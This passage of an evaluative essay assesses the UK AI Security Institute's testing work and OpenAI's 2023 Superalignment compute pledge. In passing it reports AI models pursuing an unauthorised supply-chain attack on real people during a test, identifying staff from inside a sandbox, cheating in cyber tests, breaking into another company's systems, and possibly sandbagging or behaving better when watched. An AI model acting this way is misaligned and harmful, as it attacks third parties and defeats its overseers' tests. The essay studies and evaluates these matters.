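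Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by how much they value reaching its goal, and not count on wider economic benefits. On that view, Apollo was worthwhile if landing on the moon was worth the money. This argument can't defend Canada's superclusters, because their goal was economic growth.

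## What AI safety institutes promised and what can be shown

Governments set up public AI safety institutes to test advanced AI systems, not to create jobs, so Whalley's advice to judge a mission by its goal suits them. The British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced one of the first at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute's mission as being to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI advanced quickly and unpredictably.

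The institute has since tested many of the most capable models, and companies have fixed flaws it found, but it is much harder to show that its work has made anyone safer.

### A mission without a number

The government gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It hoped the tests would act as an "early warning system" for some of the most worrying risks. The institute would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

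This was far more cautious than Canada's forecast of C$50 billion, and the government warned that tests might not reveal everything a system could do. But the mission had no deadline, no baseline and no definition of "surprise", which makes it impossible to calculate a delivery ratio.

The funding was more definite. The government had put £100 million into the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced in April 2023. Some of this was not for safety, because the taskforce also looked for uses of AI in public services, work that stayed with the department. The government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed that much. The institute could meet that condition by pointing to growing risks, without showing that it had reduced any.

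In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this would cover, so the annual amount can't be calculated. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's index of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*. By December 2025 the government called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body, but did not say how many people it had.

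### New names and different aims

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 plan had also prioritised biased outputs and effects on democracy. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, published by an American research group, criticised the turn towards defence and argued that AI systems could themselves endanger national security.

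The institute did not abandon social questions entirely. It later published studies of how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. This is easier to achieve than its earlier mission of minimising surprise to humanity, because an institute could do most of it by publishing good research. As with the Human Brain Project, evaluators should record both versions of the mission.

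The American institute changed more. The White House announced it in 2023 as part of NIST, the federal standards agency. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks now included arranging voluntary tests with companies, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American technology.

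CAISI still tests models. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in cyber skills. But CAISI now has both a commercial and a safety aim, and these could conflict if it found a serious problem in an American product. An evaluator would also have to judge CAISI partly on how well it served American companies, which was not one of the British institute's main jobs.

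### A long list of outputs

The British institute's record looks strongest at the start of the chain from inputs to impacts.

| Stage | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input | £100 million for the taskforce; £120 million more in 2026 | Shows only what the government committed |
| Output | Model tests, free software, a trends report, cyberattack simulations | Others may not act on them |
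| Outcome | Companies repaired flaws; ministers cited its findings in warnings | Both might have happened anyway |
| Impact | Possibly fewer or less serious harms | Nobody can observe harms that did not occur |

By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before release. In April that year it released Inspect, free software that gives a model tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results. The institute has since added ready-made tests and tools for reading the long records that AI agents produce. The number of other testers who rely on Inspect would be a useful measure of its outcome.

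In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50 per cent in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. The government stressed that these were controlled tests, not measurements of real-world risk or predictions.

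The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported a significant improvement by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. In July the institute found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

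These results probably did reduce surprise among people who read them. But results like these are better evidence about AI than about the institute, because if models improve quickly, the institute's charts become more alarming whether or not anyone uses them.

At least one of the institute's promises had a date. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that in July Britain would publish best practice on testing AI models (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The institute's index lists a post on international best practice dated 23 July, after a meeting of similar institutes in Seoul. The post was on time, though publishing guidance is easier than getting companies to follow it.

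### Repaired flaws and ministers' warnings

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute's tests had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Narayan named no flaw, model or date, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The companies had been more specific in September 2025, when the institute published an account of its work with them. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them.

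These are real outcomes, because developers changed products after the institutes reported problems. It is less clear what would have happened without the institutes. Companies employ their own testers and pay outsiders who report flaws, and some of them might have found the same weaknesses a few weeks later. Repairing a flaw is also a smaller decision than postponing a release, and neither the minister nor the companies mentioned a postponement in these accounts.

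The trends report contains a possible sign of wider improvement. The institute's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, and several hours in a later one. The government called this a 40-fold improvement, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. The institute's advice may explain some of the improvement, though the companies also had commercial and legal reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

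Governments have also used the institute's findings. In *AI cyber threats*, an April 2026 letter to business leaders, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AI was becoming able to do work that had required rare hacking expertise. According to *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. But Anthropic had already publicised the model's abilities and restricted access to it, so the ministers might have sent a similar letter without the institute.

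The most prominent example came in November 2026, when the AI Security Institute (2026) warned in a letter to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this was highly uncertain. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee while calling for an agreement among the G20 countries (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

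The timing makes it hard to tell whether the letter influenced this decision. The letter was dated 29 November. Burnham spoke the next day, and the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that afternoon. Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies. The letter may have persuaded him, or the institute may have supplied evidence for a policy he had already chosen.

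### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 one of the institute's tests produced the kind of surprise the institute was meant to prevent. During a routine test of cyber skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach victims through software they already trust.

The AI Security Institute itself disclosed the incident, describing "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why the model behaved this way and drew wider lessons about overseeing such models.

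The institute learned from the incident. By late September it had built a new test and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On 1 October it described security changes to its tests and the remaining work. The institute would probably have published less if it were mainly protecting its reputation.

But there had been warnings. In April the institute had put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it could see and do. The agent still worked out the institute's name and identified a member of staff. On 21 July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests. As recently as December 2025, the government had said that no model in its tests showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

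An outside investigator would ask whether the April result led to tighter controls before July. The institute's two accounts describe an incident in its own test, so it had a stake in how readers would judge the controls.

### Who has judged the institute

No independent evaluation of the institute's overall results has come to light. Auditors, members of parliament and journalists have examined it only in passing.

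The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) shows the institute on an organisation chart in its overview of the department that then ran it. The auditors noted that the department was still working out which outcomes to aim for and how to measure them. Seven months later Burnham broke up the department, so any measurement of the institute's results will now have to be done elsewhere.

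A parliamentary committee has had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director that the committee had asked for one in July, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away. This is weak evidence of a wider reluctance, because it concerns one meeting on a subject outside the institute's main work. But if the committee struggles to get a meeting, it is unlikely to be checking test records. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

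UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public agency that funds much of the country's research, has published the findings of a formal review of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concludes that the institute's value for money and fit with national priorities were "not yet satisfactory".

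The AI Security Institute could receive a verdict similar to the Alan Turing Institute's, because good research may go unused. The reviewers wanted the Turing to adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. They also wanted it to bring back outside scientific advice and agree on a way to measure value for money. UKRI asked for a plan and "critical success factors" by September 2026, which an independent assessor would then review.

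It would have been better to agree on those factors before the review. Reviewers who judge an institute's fit with national priorities may be applying priorities that the government changed after it approved the work. UKRI calls the review independent, but it also calls the Turing one of its investments, so it had an interest in the outcome (the Swedish evidence suggests that this can matter). UKRI's involvement did not prevent a critical verdict.

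### Why success is hard to see

The institute's main purpose is to help prevent events that would be rare even without it. Suppose it halves the annual chance of a disaster involving AI from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of five years without a disaster then rises from about 90 per cent (0.98⁵) to 95 per cent (0.99⁵). Five years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the institute had reduced the risk.

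Harms that occur more often provide more data, but we still can't observe what would have happened without an institute's work. Burnham said that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. That doesn't show the institute failed, because attacks might have risen even faster without its warnings.

The institute also needs developers' permission to test models before release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September it had lost early access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic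 skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would get to review the most advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials check new models before the UK AI Security Institute did. An American official said the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. But he would not promise this would last, saying that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

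Losing access leaves a gap in the institute's record that is unrelated to its skill. The threat of losing access could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass a company, much as Swedish consultants may hesitate to criticise an agency that hires them. Its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that it has not been very reluctant so far. Legal powers would make the institute less dependent on companies, at least those that operate in Britain. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked about giving the institute such powers. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

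The institute may have to keep some of its most important findings secret. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the details would help people who want to make one. The 2023 plan argued that only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive security knowledge, and said that the institute would share results where appropriate. This is sensible, but the public record could omit the institute's greatest successes and worst mistakes.

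Finally, the results depend on how much the institute spends on a test, because testers usually limit the computing power an AI agent can use before they count the attempt as a failure. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

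Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt. A tester who runs one attempt will probably conclude that the model can't do it. With 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and with 50 it is 92 per cent. A criminal may need only one success. The institute found that its limits on computing power also affected how fast AI appeared to improve, so part of any trend could come from a change in the test budget. Cheating can instead make a model look more skilled than it is. A model might also behave better than usual when it picks up signs that it is being tested, and so look safer than it is.

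### Measures that outsiders could check

An institute that is supposed to reduce surprise could make predictions for specific dates. The trends report of December 2025 found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the institute reported that the pace had quickened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The doubling time matters because task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, but eightfold if every four. The government had said that the report was not a prediction, so nobody could fairly call it wrong. But officials who read it in December may well have expected slower progress than occurred.

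Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Here are three invented predictions.

| Prediction for the next 12 months | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes the institute's hardest cyber range | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| The best free-to-download model catches up with the best closed one | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
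| Testers find a universal jailbreak in every new model | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.14 |

Someone who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would score 0.25, so this institute did better than guessing. But it could easily improve its score by adding predictions that are almost certain to be right. Nine more events that it rated 99 per cent likely, and that all happened, would cut the average to 0.03 without making its hard predictions any more accurate. Outsiders should choose the questions and compare the institute with other forecasters who answered the same ones. They should also set the test budget in advance, because the institute runs many of the tests that would show whether its predictions were right. If a prediction is too sensitive to publish, the National Audit Office could keep a sealed copy and score it later.

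A log of decisions would help show what a developer would have done without the institute. Before the institute reports its results, the developer would write down its planned release date, its safeguards and every flaw it already knew about. If the developer lists 15 flaws and the institute finds 12, of which 6 are on that list, the institute can claim credit for only the 6 new flaws.

The same log allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The institute found 6 of the developer's 15 flaws, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, the 12 it found imply a total of 30. Together the teams found 21, which leaves about 9 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too.

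Developers could game the log by leaving known flaws off their lists, which would please the institute and do them little harm. The institute could count trivial flaws as separate discoveries. An outside expert should rate how serious each flaw is, and auditors should compare the developer's list with its internal records. Ministers could keep a similar log by recording their plans before the institute briefs them. Such a log might have shown whether Burnham wanted a G20 agreement before the November letter, but officials could write plans so vague that any later decision would appear to follow the evidence.

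Outsiders could test the institute's skill more directly by hiding 20 weaknesses in a model and counting how many the institute's testers find. Unlike with real flaws, the outsiders would know what there was to find. The testers might learn to look only for the kinds of weakness that the outsiders like to plant, so different people should set the test each time. The institute has already run an "auditing game" to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

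The institute could also publish the share of major models that it tested before release, with the number of days it had and the version it received. This share could mislead if a company handed over an unfinished model two days before launch, or if the institute classed any model it missed as minor. Even an accurate figure of 90 per cent could leave out the most dangerous model, so a list of untested models would be more useful than the percentage.

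Independent evaluators would have to check all of these records. A team with security clearance could pick a random sample of tests and repeat them with ten times the computing power. If a model succeeded in 20 per cent of the institute's attempts and 60 per cent of the team's, the institute's standard amount of computing power would be too small to support reassuring conclusions. The check would not be independent if the institute chose the sample or the evaluators. Few people are qualified, and many of them will have worked for the institute or for the companies it tests, so Parliament or the National Audit Office should appoint the evaluators and publish their connections. The evaluators would need to start well before the promised funding ends in 2030, because they cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

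## Pledges of money and computing power for AI safety research

Funders often promise money or computing power for AI safety research without saying what the headline figure includes or when they will spend it. This makes the promises hard to check. They should be easy to check, because funders have to count these inputs anyway, whereas nobody may ever be able to measure how much an AI safety institute reduces risk. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known promise of money or computing power for safety research in July 2023, and more than three years later outsiders still can't tell whether the company is keeping it.

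### From an announcement to usable research

A pledge of money goes through five stages. The funder announces an amount, puts it in a formal budget and awards it to particular researchers. The researchers then spend it and, if the work goes well, produce something others can use, such as a testing method or software. Pledges of computing power go through much the same stages, except that a company allocates time on its chips instead of awarding grants.

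Suppose a government announces £100 million for safety research over five years. After two years it has budgeted £40 million and awarded £25 million, and researchers have spent £10 million. That is 10 per cent of the announced sum, 25 per cent of the budget so far, or 40 per cent of the awards. Slow spending at this point is understandable because laboratories need time to hire people. Canada's superclusters also underspent early on. A gap that remains at the end is more serious. The European Commission announced €1 billion for the Human Brain Project, which ran for its full ten years on about €600 million.

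The £100 million may also contain much less new money than it seems to.

| Part of the announcement | Headline value (£ million) | New value (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Money the government had already announced last year | 40 | 0 |
| Cloud computing credits from a company, at list price | 30 | 18 |
| A foundation's gift | 10 | 10 |
| New government money | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

The credits are an in-kind contribution, meaning goods or services instead of cash. They are worth £18 million because large customers in this example usually get 40 per cent off the list price. Spread over five years, the £48 million comes to £9.6 million a year. If the foundation also includes its £10 million in its own announcement, anyone who adds the two announcements will count that money twice.

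### Funds with several backers

Real funds overlap like this too. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects. It had reached the third stage within about seven months, which is quick for a new research fund.

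Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which an estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety would have to count only once, either as part of the fund or as the company's own spending. Amazon's cloud business also offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits, which are worth less than cash to a team that mainly needs to pay salaries.

Canada's AI safety institute is also a partner in the Alignment Project. In 2024, the Canadian government promised the institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year for all its work. If some of that money goes to the Alignment Project, it could appear in both countries' totals.

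In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a smaller pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, with initial funding of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Pooling prevents any single company from choosing all the research, but it makes each backer's contribution harder to track.

None of these headline totals shows how much researchers have spent. To follow the money further, outsiders would need each fund's yearly awards and payments, with cash and credits listed separately for each backer.

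### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made its pledge when it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

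It also set a research goal of solving the core technical challenges within the same four years, by July 2027. OpenAI admitted that it might fail. Unusually for a research mission, it said what success would involve: evidence and arguments that convinced other specialists the problem was solved.

The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to computing power that OpenAI already had, or had arranged to get, by July 2023. In an update for the British AI safety summit that October, OpenAI (2023) confirmed this reading by referring to the compute it "had secured by June 2023". It now said only that it planned to dedicate the 20 per cent.

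Many people thought the pledge was larger than it was. The South China Morning Post ran a headline saying the work would consume a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike encouraged that impression by writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### A fixed share of a growing total

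The two readings differ greatly if a company grows quickly. Suppose a company has 10,000 identical chips in July 2023, pledges 20 per cent of them, and then doubles its total every year.

| July | Total chips | Pledged chips | Pledged share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 2025 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 2027 | 160,000 | 2,000 | 1.25% |

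A fifth of the company's current computing power would be 32,000 chips by July 2027, or 16 times what it pledged.

Even 2,000 chips may be an overestimate, because that figure assumes the company reserves them for all four years. The company could instead mean to provide one year's work from 2,000 chips, spread over four years. Researchers would then have only 500 chips at a time, or about 0.3 per cent of the total by the end of the four years.

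Safety researchers need to experiment on advanced models, which tend to take more computing power to train and run with each generation. A fixed amount of computing power therefore allows fewer experiments on the newest models as time passes. A company may still have reasonable grounds for promising a fixed amount, since it can't be sure how much computing power it will have in four years, and safety researchers don't automatically need more chips because more people are using a chatbot.

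### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the team into its broader research.

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn's six sources said the team got far less, through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused.

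All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The refusals also indicate that the team had experiments it wanted to run, which weakens one possible defence of the company, that 25 people could not have used so many chips.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The sources thought that without Sutskever, the team had no member with enough influence to argue for its share. A pledge with a yearly minimum would have depended less on one person's standing in the company.

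The New Yorker quantified the shortfall in an April 2026 investigation. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Because older chips are usually slower, the team's share of chips can overstate its share of computing power. If the rest of a company's chips are three times as fast, 2 per cent of the chips provide only about 0.7 per cent of the computing power.

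The delivery ratio depends on how the 20 per cent was to be spread over time, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the amount. If OpenAI owed the team 20 per cent every year from the first day, then 1 to 2 per cent gives a ratio of 0.05 to 0.10. The pledge could also have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, which gives a ratio of 0.2 to 0.4. It could even have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth, in which case the team was on schedule when OpenAI closed it.

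These ratios also assume that the New Yorker's percentages are of the 2023 total. If they are of a later, larger total, the team received somewhat more than the ratios indicate. In the invented company, 2 per cent of the chips in July 2024 is 400, or 4 per cent of the original 10,000.

### OpenAI's reply

In a letter in the summer of 2024, the US Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to put 20 per cent of its computing resources into AI safety research. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would. The company said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI rather than one team. On 1 August, Altman described it as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

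The original announcement supports part of this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. Alignment work elsewhere in the company could therefore count towards the pledge, so OpenAI may have delivered more than the team's 1 to 2 per cent.

However, the 2023 announcement does not support counting every kind of safety work towards the pledge. OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described this as additional to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer. By 2024 the pledge covered "safety efforts" of any kind, and the period had changed from four years to "multi-year". The addition of "at least" made the pledge sound stronger, but it was now much easier to keep because more kinds of work counted.

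### The pledge in 2026

In May 2026, two years after the Superalignment team closed, an OpenAI safety page still said that the company had set up the team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem, according to *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. With no date attached, "our compute" suggests a larger promise than the one OpenAI made, though the wording may be old text that nobody had updated.

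Another 20 per cent figure, unrelated to the 2023 pledge, appeared that August. OpenAI had slowed some of its training after its models broke into another company's systems during a test, and it had expanded the automated monitoring of its most capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that this monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing power used to run the trained models. Constantin (2026) reported the figure under the headline *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing power it was monitoring.

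Monitoring could still count towards the pledge, because it is plainly a safety effort. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented company's 80,000 chips in 2026 run models that need monitoring. Monitoring them takes an extra 20 per cent, or 2,000 chips, which is the number the company pledged in 2023. On the wider definition, the company could keep its promise through monitoring alone, without giving any chips to alignment research. Monitoring might well be the better use of the chips in a year when models were breaking out of tests, but it mostly protects against today's models, whereas the pledge was for research on controlling much more advanced ones.

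In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman distinguished alignment research from monitoring, saying that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to both. The company's August statement promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research. Neither included a figure for alignment research.

| Stage | Public evidence on OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|
| Announced | 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023, over four years |
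| Formally budgeted | No public figure; Kahn's sources described quarterly budgets far below 20% |
| Allocated | About 1–2% to the Superalignment team, according to press reports; no public figure for other teams |
| Spent | No public figure |
| Turned into usable research | Some published work, but no accepted solution |

The published work includes a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling a superintelligence. The team produced research with little computing power, though one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that keeping increasingly capable systems aligned was a challenge the whole field would need to address, which suggests it did not consider the problem solved.

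The four-year period ends in July 2027, so it is too early to calculate a final delivery ratio. Even then, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to calculate one unless the company publishes its 2023 total and what it has spent since.

### Terms for a checkable pledge

OpenAI could have made its promise checkable by adding a few details. The right-hand column shows how the invented company might do it.

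| Term | OpenAI, July 2023 | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | 2,000 chips running all year, or 17.5 million chip-hours annually |
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date", with no total | 10,000 chips installed on 1 July 2023, excluding orders |
| Dates | Four years, with no yearly minimum | The full amount every year until July 2027 |
| Eligible uses | Aligning superintelligence; later, safety work across the company | Research on aligning future models, with monitoring and product tests reported separately |
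| Public record | None promised | Chip-hours used for each purpose, every six months |
| Outside check | None promised | An auditor with access to the company's computing records |

(A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If the company switches to faster chips, it should convert the hours so that researchers get the same computing power.)

A funder pledging money should state the same terms, along with how much of the total is new, how much is cash, and which partners are contributing. The British Treasury's £120 million for the AI Security Institute doesn't meet this standard because it has no stated period.

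A company may object that publishing its total computing power would help its rivals. The auditor could see the total in confidence and publish only the percentage. Managers may also worry about chips sitting idle when researchers have no experiments ready. They could lend those chips to other teams, provided they recorded the hours as unused and gave them back to the researchers later.

The auditor's hardest job would be deciding what counts as safety research. Chinese firms booked ordinary expenses as research to qualify for a tax cut, and an AI company could label product work as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. The auditor could take a random sample of computing jobs, ask outside researchers to classify them without seeing the company's labels, and adjust the total if the classifications and labels differed.

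In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. An auditor could work under similar arrangements to check how a company divides its computing power, although that task is closer to accounting than to testing models. Publishing the total computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 would now reveal very little to competitors, because the figure is more than three years old.
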